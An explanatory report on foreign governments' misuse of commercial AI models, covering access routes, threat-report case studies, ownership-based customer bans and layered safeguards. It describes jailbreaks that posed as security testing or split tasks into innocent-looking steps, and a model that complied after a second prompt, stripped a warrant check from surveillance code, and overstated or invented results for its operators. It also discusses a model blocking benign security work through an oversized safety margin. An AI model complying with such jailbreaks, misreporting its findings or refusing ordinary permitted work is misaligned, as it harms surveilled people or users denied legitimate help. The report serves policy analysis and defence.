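# What AI companies can do to keep foreign governments from misusing their models

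## How foreign governments obtain and misuse commercial AI models

Companies in the United States, China and Europe train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them across borders. They include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) in the United States, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen) in China, and Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, in Paris. The most capable models available at a given time are called frontier models. They can write software, translate, sort through documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A ministry can use these abilities for ordinary work, but intelligence services can also use them to spy and police forces can use them to target dissidents, and some already do.

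Misuse by a foreign government means that a state other than the company's home state, or someone acting on that state's behalf, uses a model for espionage, cyberattacks, repression, covert influence or weapons work. Which governments are foreign depends on the company, so China's Ministry of State Security is a foreign user for OpenAI, and the CIA would be one for Moonshot AI. The state does not have to be hostile to the company's home country. The definition also covers a foreign government that uses an American model to watch its own citizens. It does not cover the American government doing the same to Americans, though people may object to that just as strongly.

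Purpose matters in the definition because much use by state institutions is harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a review of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", which found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The phrase "on that state's behalf" is harder to apply. The same report describes Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones and who claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence. Anthropic judged that the team was not a state entity, but it could not verify the funding claim, and whether the team fits the definition depends on that claim.

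### Six routes to a model

How much a company can do depends largely on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and let customers use the models through a website or an API, which connects a customer's software to a model on the provider's computers. This lets the companies apply safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. They can train the model to refuse, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look harmful) and close accounts.

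The simplest route is to use an ordinary account. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators described in its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Staff of Iranian state propaganda bodies also used VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, according to Anthropic. An AI company has the most control over this route because every request passes through its computers. It can block a request, demand proof of identity or ban the user, but it cannot take back an answer or finished software that the user has already copied.

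A government that expects a provider to refuse it can go through a front company or a proxy reseller, which sells access to users the provider turns away. These resellers are also called "transfer stations", and some use credentials stolen from legitimate customers. The provider still runs the model and the classifiers but no longer knows who is using the model. Anthropic traced one account, opened with a randomly generated email address, to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory. Banning such an account removes the reseller, who may return under another name.

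Governments also buy models openly, as any firm does. The company then knows its customer, can write limits into the contract and can end the service if the customer breaks them. This last power is considerable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how government users in allied countries lost access without warning in June 2026. Anthropic had switched off its two most advanced models worldwide after an American export control order, which requires a government licence before foreign persons may receive a technology. The company has less control if the contract lets the government run the model on its own closed network, where the company may see no requests.

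In distillation, a developer trains its own model on answers collected in bulk from another model. The new model gains some of the original's abilities but not its safeguards, and the developer does not need a copy of the original's weights. Distillation is illicit when the developer does it covertly and against the provider's terms. The provider can watch for bulk collection and limit how much of the model's reasoning its answers reveal, but it cannot control the finished copy. Anthropic attributes campaigns of this kind to seven labs in China. These labs are companies, not government ministries, so distillation gives a government access to a model's abilities only if the copy ends up serving that government.

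A state can also steal a model's weights. The company can guard against theft, but it cannot control how a stolen copy is used, since the thief can run the model anywhere and train the refusals out of it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so a foreign government does not need to steal them. The developer decides whether and when to publish, which dangerous abilities to test for beforehand and what refusals to train in. After publication it has little influence over how the model is used, and the refusals may not prevent much misuse. Woodward and Rogoyski report on British and American government tests of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, in which the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

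Users combine these routes. One China-based researcher, whom Anthropic linked to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. The software was also connected to a second model running on an internal network. Anthropic banned the accounts but could not control the second model.

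### Espionage

Most of what the public knows about such misuse comes from threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they detected and stopped. The best-known case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group it attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it found them.

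The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from examining a network to breaking into it, or deciding which data to take. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for the rest, which Anthropic estimates was 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example of data theft, the model ran for two to six hours and the human spent five to twenty minutes reviewing.

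Anthropic inferred that percentage from the pace and volume of requests, and it measures effort; people still made the key decisions. Investigators confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check what it told them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, outside analysts saw unsophisticated and mostly open-source tools, and thought the novelty lay in the orchestration and volume.

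The operators got past Claude's training to refuse with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and they gave the model tasks that each looked innocent in isolation. The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection, but by then it had broken into some of its targets.

The evidence of harm is stronger for GTG-20006, a suspected Russian operation that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. One of its operators speaks Russian, and Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who the American and British governments say belong to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations in the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations: ministries,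 embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The count is of targets, not confirmed break-ins, and is evidently a minimum, since the investigators mention scans of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

The group is confirmed to have exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components, taken the complete software development kit of a drone vision system, and, in a separate campaign, copied mail records from at least eight organisations. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and reworked it when it was detected. Each new detection used to slow attackers down, but Anthropic argues that the burden now falls on defenders, "at least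 in theory".

### Surveillance, influence and weapons

A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude in place of an engineering department to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the platform covers all three national mobile operators, about 25 million SIM cards, and can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but at the subscriber's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes the dossiers. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Mali's security services detain and abduct opposition figures, journalists and activists, so the intelligence service is likely to use the platform against such people. Anthropic banned the account, but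 the ban did not affect the platform, which runs on local models on the service's own premises.

A ban does more to disrupt an agency that needs the model every day. Anthropic found three operations, linked to Chinese municipal police and state security, that used Claude for what the party-state calls "stability maintenance". A local state security bureau had Claude produce daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked it for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A police academy student used it to single out ten private citizens for "control", a category that includes coercive summonses and close monitoring. Claude refused at first but complied when the student prompted it again. In another case it complied over many sessions without any intervention, and Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

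Influence operations are harder to judge because success means changing what people think. Anthropic linked one account, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close partner of the United States. Its user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood, created a front organisation using the identity of a real Swiss one, profiled 18 members of the European Parliament, and ghost-wrote testimony that didn't mention the UAE for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. The outcome is unclear from Anthropic's account. In its summary of trends, Anthropic lists ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", apparently from this operation, but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

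Investigators rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories range from content that stays within one community on one platform to content with very wide reach. Anthropic placed the Emirati operation in Category Three. Most of the influence content it found drew little or no real engagement, and the exceptions were mainly material that state radio and television carried.

In its latest report, dated 8 October 2026, OpenAI rated an influence operation Category Five for the first time. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that Russian operators ran a front institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. OpenAI based the rating on evidence that the campaign had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. It could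 not corroborate all the successes that the operators claimed in their internal reports, and it found them asking ChatGPT to look for incidents they could take credit for. A separate Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented bylines in what OpenAI called "small to medium outlets", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026).

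The model's part in these campaigns can be small. The Social Research Center's unwitting staff produced most of its original content. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 promoted a fake expert institute. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work. The campaign used ChatGPT for social media posts and some logos.

Chinese users appear repeatedly in OpenAI's reports, seeking help with both propaganda and surveillance. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two banned clusters of accounts. One of them, the subject of OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), wrote comments and cartoons against American technology policy and also wanted help designing systems to monitor social media. Accounts linked to Chinese government entities had asked for proposals for such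 systems a year earlier, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked for edits to status reports, which showed OpenAI a much larger effort to suppress dissent. Google also publishes on misuse, including a threat tracker on adversarial distillation from earlier in 2026 that Anthropic cites.

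Weapons work is newer in these reports, and its effects are the least certain. Anthropic's six cases come from China, Russia and Yemen. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to help write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why. A China-based user, probably tied to a defence manufacturer, produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system with Claude's help. Nobody outside these programmes knows whether Claude's help brought either weapon closer to service.

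### How far to trust threat reports

The companies that publish these accounts own the products that the spies used, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. The companies may also have a commercial motive. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI developers, who need enormous sums of capital, mix their product releases with alarming announcements about how dangerous the products are, particularly in cyber security. A company's report that a great power's spies chose its model fits that pattern well.

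However, Anthropic also reported facts that reflect badly on it, including that Claude invented results, that a second prompt got past its safeguards, and that the Malian platform kept running after the ban. These admissions are more credible than claims to have found the first case of something. Outsiders have also confirmed some of the findings. The investigative project All Eyes On Wagner tipped Anthropic off about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved, and Microsoft had described one of GTG-20006's methods of theft in July 2026. But outsiders see only the victims or the published content, so Anthropic is the only source for how much of the work the model did.

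Companies are more confident in some attributions than in others. Anthropic has high confidence in the Emirati link. In another case, the surveillance and attempted recruitment of Uyghurs in Syria, it has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security and not the agency itself. OpenAI thought that the Iranian fake journalists looked like the work of a hired commercial firm. The hardest example is probably a group in Changsha that Anthropic calls GTG-10007. It surveyed foreign government networks and collected material that matched Chinese intelligence priorities, but two of its members were undergraduates, and its hands-on intrusions hit only victims inside China. A state operation, a contractor or a few ambitious students could have left those traces. The difference matters a great deal to a company that restricts access based on who the customer is, but hardly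 matters to one that bans people for what they do, since the conduct breaks its rules either way.

Each provider also sees only its own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. According to Axios, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how operators who spread their work over several models use any one of them.

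The published reports are good evidence that states misuse commercial AI models, but weak evidence of how often they do so or how much the models help them. The largest gap is the cases that nobody detected. Distilled, stolen and downloaded models send no requests to the original developer, so its threat team has no activity to examine. The published cases therefore skew heavily towards ordinary accounts and resellers, and probably towards careless users. The Iranian propagandists, for example, hid their location but repeatedly named their institutions in conversation with the model. The number of cases can't show how common misuse is or whether it is growing, because it also rises when a company hires more investigators. And none of the reports can establish what the same operators would have achieved without the model.

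### When a company shares responsibility

The state that spies on people or locks them up is mainly to blame. A company may share the blame on three grounds: it could have foreseen the misuse, contributed to it, and could have prevented it.

It is easy to show that a provider could have foreseen state misuse in general, but hard to show that it could have recognised a particular user's misuse at the time. After GTG-1002, no large provider can claim to be surprised by state espionage with its model. The purpose of the Malian consultant's project was clear from its dossiers and lack of warrants. But a Moscow procurement manager who used Claude to get around European trade controls sent requests for quotes and supplier lookups, and Anthropic observes that each of these was mundane on its own.

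How much a model contributes to the misuse varies just as widely, from writing a few promotional posts for a fake institute to doing most of the engineering for a national surveillance system. One could object that the user would have found another model, but that affects only how much difference the company made, not whether it took part.

A company can usually do something to prevent misuse if it runs the model on its own computers, but not once it has published the weights. That does not by itself excuse the company, because it could have chosen not to publish. Preventing misuse can also mean blocking legitimate research. Anthropic's classifiers largely did not block two state-supported research projects on toxins. This was by design, since the same work can lead to a painkiller or a poison, and it is not clear from the requests which one the user wants. A filter strict enough to stop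 both projects would also have blocked a lot of legitimate pharmacology research.

People who accept all three grounds still disagree about what a conscientious company should do. Some would refuse customers by country and ownership, so that a firm controlled by a listed state gets no service, whatever it says about its plans. Others would judge conduct and ban anyone who builds a watch list, wherever they live. Some favor vetted access, which limits the strongest models, or their less restricted versions, to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Advocates of openness would sell and publish widely, because they expect defenders and ordinary users to gain more than spies do. Those who doubt that a private firm should make foreign policy would leave the decision to the home government, which has intelligence and legal powers that companies lack. And some would apply the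 same human-rights test to every government, including the company's own.

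## The case for refusing customers by country and ownership

A provider can refuse a customer because of where it is or who owns it, before the customer sends any requests. Among the large American developers, Anthropic has taken this furthest, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives the reasoning. Authoritarian governments can legally require companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and those companies find it hard to resist, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. A Singapore subsidiary with honest managers therefore carries much the same risk as its parent in China, so the provider should look at who controls the customer.

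The argument also works only if the customer has something a government would want. Anthropic names applications built with Claude that end up serving military and intelligence services, and model answers that a firm can use for distillation. An AI laboratory or a maker of surveillance cameras could plausibly have one of these. A hotel chain that uses Claude to answer booking emails is much less likely to, though Anthropic's rule covers it too. Anthropic also worries that such firms could use its models to compete with technology companies from the United States and allied countries. That is a separate reason, because selling a rival product isn't misuse by a government, and it will persuade only people who already want American firms to win.

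### Country lists, location checks and identity documents

The simplest measure is a list of countries. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where the company offers its API, and any country missing from it is unsupported. The list omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. But it includes Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Eritrea and Turkmenistan, so OpenAI is clearly not choosing countries by how they are governed. It also includes Mali and the United Arab Emirates, so it would not have kept the builder of Mali's surveillance platform or the Emirati influence operators, who used Claude, from using ChatGPT.

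Companies exclude countries for several reasons. Anthropic cites legal, regulatory and security risks. Some exclusions follow from sanctions. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in which OpenAI forbids use "in or for the benefit of" any country under an American embargo. The words "for the benefit of" extend the ban to a user in Dubai who works for a client in Tehran.

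To enforce a list, the provider looks up the country of a user's internet address. It can also check where the user's bank card comes from. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company blocks anyone who pays with a method from outside its supported countries. An honest user who opened an account in a supported country may have trouble logging in while travelling, and the error can continue after they return home until they clear their browser's cookies. A VPN defeats the address check, as the Russian and Iranian operators found. The payment check is probably harder to get past, because the user needs a foreign card or a helper who has one.

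A stricter provider can ask a person for a passport or a firm for registration papers, then check them against the name on the payment and government lists of restricted parties. This ties the account to a real person or firm. However, a passport shows a person's citizenship but not their employer, and an intelligence service can recruit someone with genuine papers. Dissidents also have good reason not to let a foreign company keep copies of their passports.

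A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can pass every one of these checks honestly, because it has a local address, a local bank account and valid local papers. Anthropic changed its terms in September 2025 because companies from restricted regions were gaining access through subsidiaries like this.

### Working out who owns a customer

Anthropic now refuses to serve any organisation controlled by owners in a place where it does not offer its products, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* adds that the ban also covers organisations that reach Claude through cloud services. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*, called it the first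 formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company.

The word "indirectly" matters because large groups own firms through other firms. Suppose a parent company in an unsupported region owns 60% of firm A, and firm A owns 60% of firm B. Multiplying the two stakes gives the parent a 36% economic share of B, well under half. But the parent has a majority of the votes in A, so it decides how A casts its 60% of the votes in B, and it can normally choose B's directors. If the stake is measured by control instead of economic share, B is majority-controlled by the parent.

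Control is the better measure for a rule about compulsion, because the parent can give B orders on a government's behalf even if it collects only a minority of B's profit. Multiplying ownership shares would also make the rule easy to escape by adding firms to the chain. If B owned 60% of a firm C, the parent's share of C would be about 22%, although the parent could still direct every firm in the chain. Anthropic's announcement contains no formula, but its general wording about control covers B however ownership is calculated.

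Multiplying is sometimes the stricter method. Suppose the parent owns 40% of A, A owns 60% of B, and the parent also owns 30% of B directly. Multiplication gives 24% plus 30%, or 54%, which is above the threshold. If the provider follows majority control, A does not count as the parent's firm, so only the direct 30% counts and B passes. But a shareholder with 40% often controls a company in practice if the other shares are widely scattered, so a provider that wants to find real control has to look at voting arrangements as well as percentages.

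The American government has used a similar test for longer. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains that the Treasury's 50 percent rule covers entities at least half owned by parties on its main sanctions list. The Commerce Department's lists historically had no such rule, so an unlisted subsidiary could receive goods that its listed parent could not. In September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the affiliates rule to change that, and based its ownership test on the Treasury's.

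National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* describes how the Commerce test works. The exporter adds together the stakes of all listed parties, so a firm is covered if two listed firms own 30% and 20% of it. A subsidiary covered by the rule then counts as a restricted owner of the next firm down. If the parent in the first example were on Commerce's Entity List, the rule would cover A and therefore B, even though the multiplied stake is 36%. If the listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* identifies this as one way the rule goes further than the Treasury's.

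| Rule | Whose stakes count | Threshold | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | Parties on the sanctions list | 50% or more | In force |
| Commerce's affiliates rule | Firms on the Entity List or Military End-User List, and some parties on the sanctions list | 50% or more | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's rule | Any company headquartered in a region that Anthropic does not serve | More than 50%, or control through ownership | In force |

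Anthropic's ownership threshold is slightly looser, since a Chinese firm that owns exactly half of a joint venture does not exceed 50%, but its rule is otherwise far broader. The government tests start from a set of named parties, while Anthropic's starts from every company in the region, whether or not any government has accused it of anything. Anthropic's rule also applies wherever the customer operates, so it covers a Chinese group's subsidiary in California, which the Commerce rule leaves out because it excludes entities in the United States.

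The affiliates rule is suspended through 10 January 2027. The Commerce Department first suspended it for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule's text is unchanged and that its requirements will return when the suspension ends unless the bureau acts again.

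### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do

OpenAI and Google sell to companies that Anthropic refuses. According to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026), both companies confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales are legal, and reinstating the affiliates rule would not by itself change that, because the rule does not cover the 1260H list.

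OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access", it told the Financial Times, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, contain no ownership test. Instead, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI may suspend a business customer when the law requires it, when the customer breaches the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or when suspension is needed to prevent harm. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that a new usage policy, effective 20 November 2026, requires customers to get prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses. Businesses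 that pass on direct access to OpenAI's models will also need approval.

Google offers its AI services in Singapore and Hong Kong, the second of which is not on OpenAI's list. Google's usage policy prohibits distillation. The company concedes that geographical restrictions alone do not stop sophisticated users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units*.

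Anthropic offers Claude directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Ant Financial and ByteDance among firms that allegedly kept using Claude through overseas subsidiaries, VPNs and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. When a cloud company holds the contract and the billing records, it can more easily find out who owns the customer than Anthropic can, so Anthropic's ownership rule depends on the cloud company's checks.

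Alibaba's case allows a rough comparison of the two policies. OpenAI had allowed users affiliated with Alibaba, then suspended them in June 2026 because it suspected distillation, and reported them to the American government. The same month, Anthropic told Congress that Alibaba had used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach Claude despite the ban. If both companies are right, neither policy kept Alibaba out, but a provider that sells openly to a subsidiary at least knows whose requests it is reading.

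### Objections and replies

A rule against serving customers from certain countries or with certain owners takes a few sentences to state, and the provider can apply it without reading anyone's conversations. It also works when nobody can prove a link to a government, as with the hacking group in Changsha.

The rule is hard to apply because many private companies do not publish their shareholders and some owners hide behind nominees. According to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the Commerce Department would expect an exporter that has reason to suspect a listed owner to work out the ownership percentages. If the exporter could not, it might need a licence before going ahead. An AI company that applies its own rule has no licensing office to ask, so it must refuse the customer or risk serving it. Anthropic admits that its ban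 is hard to enforce, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), and proxy resellers can hide the real user.

A 50% threshold also misses companies that a state controls through a minority stake. A state fund might own 30% of a company and have the right to appoint its chief executive. Anthropic's general wording covers any control that comes from ownership, so Anthropic can still refuse such a customer, but it must then investigate each case, and the rule loses much of its simplicity. The wording does not cover a firm that has no state shareholder but depends on a ministry for most of its contracts, even though the ministry may have as much influence as an owner would.

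Critics also object that the approach shuts out people who do no harm. A ban on users in China blocks journalists as well as the police who monitor them. It also blocks civilian science like that which Anthropic found at state institutions. Supporters usually reply that a firm's present behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do under orders. That is a reasonable answer for a large technology group but not for a dissident, who is trying to avoid the state and has fewer ways around a ban than an intelligence service does. A provider could exempt people whose identity it has checked, if they are willing to risk giving their names.

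The most serious objection is that the provider discriminates by treating nationality as evidence of bad intent. Anthropic has a good answer on intent, because its argument doesn't depend on what employees want and would hold even if all of them meant well. The 50% test also depends on where the owning companies are headquartered, not on anyone's nationality. A Chinese engineer at a French firm keeps access to Claude, while an American in ByteDance's New York office loses it.

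But a company can still lose access because of who owns it, however well it behaves. Governments that keep blacklists usually offer a way to contest them. A firm on the Entity List can request removal with an application that the Bureau of Industry and Security estimates takes 15 hours to complete. Alibaba is challenging its place on the Pentagon's list in an American court and calls the designation "arbitrary and capricious". Anthropic's announcement mentions no such procedure. The company could let a subsidiary show that its parent has no access to its accounts or data, though a determined government might still get around any barrier between them.

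Democracies can also legally compel companies to cooperate. American authorities can order companies to hand over data, so a Chinese or European developer could use the same argument to refuse American customers. Defenders of refusing customers by country would answer that independent courts and a free press limit what a democracy can demand in secret. That distinction is fair, but it implies that providers should judge countries by their institutions. OpenAI's list of supported countries does not follow that standard, since it includes Eritrea and Turkmenistan.

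### How China and its companies have responded

Alibaba has applied similar reasoning to a foreign supplier. It classified Claude Code as high-risk and told its staff to use Qoder, its own programming tool, according to *علي بابا تمنع موظفيها من استخدام "كود كلود"* on the Arabic-language news site الوكيل الإخباري. Alibaba gave up little by doing this, since it had its own product to promote. The move also fits Cook's prediction that the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because Chinese groups were already choosing domestic models. An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

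The Chinese government has aimed its public anger at a wider target, the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. The foreign ministry hit back in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Other critics think exclusion helps China. After the United States ordered in June 2026 that foreign nationals be excluded from Anthropic's latest models, Lo (2026) argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that the order only drew the world's attention to China's open alternatives.

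Trade negotiations give better evidence of what Beijing thinks of ownership tests. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. China is unlikely to have made that trade if it thought ownership tests had no effect, although the affiliates rule covers all kinds of exports, not just AI. Anthropic's rule is a term in a private contract, so the US government could not suspend it, and it stayed in force during the truce.

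## The case for judging users by what they do

OpenAI argues that nationality alone shouldn't decide who gets access. A provider would then need another way to find the spies among its customers, and the main one is to watch what people do with the model and stop those who misuse it, wherever they come from.

Supporters argue that state operators hide where they are, so screening users by location mostly stops people who are honest about theirs, most of whom are harmless. Misuse is harder to hide than a location, because someone who wants help with malware has to ask for it, and the provider can see the request.

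An identity check can also miss criminals or spies who steal a legitimate customer's access. Anthropic describes how suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's API keys, the codes that software uses to log in to a model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to a real business, so checking its ownership papers would not have helped the provider detect the thieves.

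Investigators also can no longer recognise a state by its skill. Anthropic found individuals working alone to run campaigns against many victims, which would have required a team of specialists a year earlier, and it no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. Judging users by their conduct is also the only way to catch misuse from countries on the supported lists, such as Mali and the United Arab Emirates.

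### The layers, from refusal to shared warnings

Providers combine several safeguards because each has known gaps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, describes the usual set in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

The developer first trains the model to refuse. It shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, then rewards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. The Forum considers it an open question whether this training is reliable. One reason for doubt, according to Kumari in *Explained*, is that developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a jailbreak exploits this tension by making a harmful request look acceptable. A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, but the Forum warns that removing everything relevant would make the model much less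 useful to defenders and scientists.

The next safeguard is classifiers, which are separate from the model, so a prompt that persuades the model to help still has to get past them. Kumari reports that when Anthropic tested 10,000 jailbreak prompts, adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. OpenAI is developing a type of classifier that monitors signals inside the model as it writes and can interrupt an answer midway.

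A 4.4% success rate is low for one attempt, but a state operator can make many. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, the operator would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one version of a prompt will probably block a similar one. Repeated failures also leave evidence that the company can look for.

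To find such trails, the provider uses software to search stored requests across accounts for patterns that no single request would show, such as several accounts working on the same target. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so the company has to store data long enough to connect them.

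Human investigators then work out what the user is doing and which other accounts belong to the same operation. Their evidence on GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage group, was a Russian-speaking operator's online handle, the group's methods and its choice of targets. If they find misuse, the company bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve the earlier layers.

Finally, the company shares its findings, because a banned operator can open an account with a competitor. Anthropic passes intelligence to authorities and other companies when it thinks this is appropriate. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give the government threat reports before publishing them. Customers in other countries may be less comfortable with this than American customers.

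Refusals and classifiers work within seconds, but an investigation can take days. A spy who gets past the refusals and classifiers may finish part of the job before anyone closes the account.

### The safety margin and Claude Fable 5

A classifier can mistakenly let a harmful request through or block a harmless one. Developers can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, and calls this extra caution the safety margin.

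The margin catches harmful requests that look mild. It also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak. If a user finds a phrasing that gets slightly more past the classifier than it should, and the margin is wide, the extra answers will probably still be harmless.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a much larger margin than any of its earlier models. It divides cyber security requests into four groups. The classifiers are meant to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of a power grid. They also block high-risk dual-use work, which serves both attackers and defenders, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw. Anthropic expects to allow many requests for low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning systems that anyone can reach from the internet, but it still blocks a large fraction of them, and these blocks make up much of the margin. The classifiers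 should block the last group, benign work such as debugging, only by mistake.

Security researchers noticed the effect within days. In *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, Bai (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force complaining that Fable 5 refused anything even loosely related to cyber security, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, thought it was reacting to keywords. Anthropic conceded that the filters were stricter than would be ideal. It sent blocked cyber requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the company said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. The rate would be much higher for someone who works on security all day.

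Even this margin did not block everything Anthropic wanted it to. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. After their report led to the export control order that took the model off the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

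The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so we can't infer from it how well the classifier will work against new ones. Anthropic says the technique was also of little use to attackers, because every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the fix interrupted honest programmers more often while barely hindering spies. It probably did more to resolve the dispute with the government than to prevent attacks.

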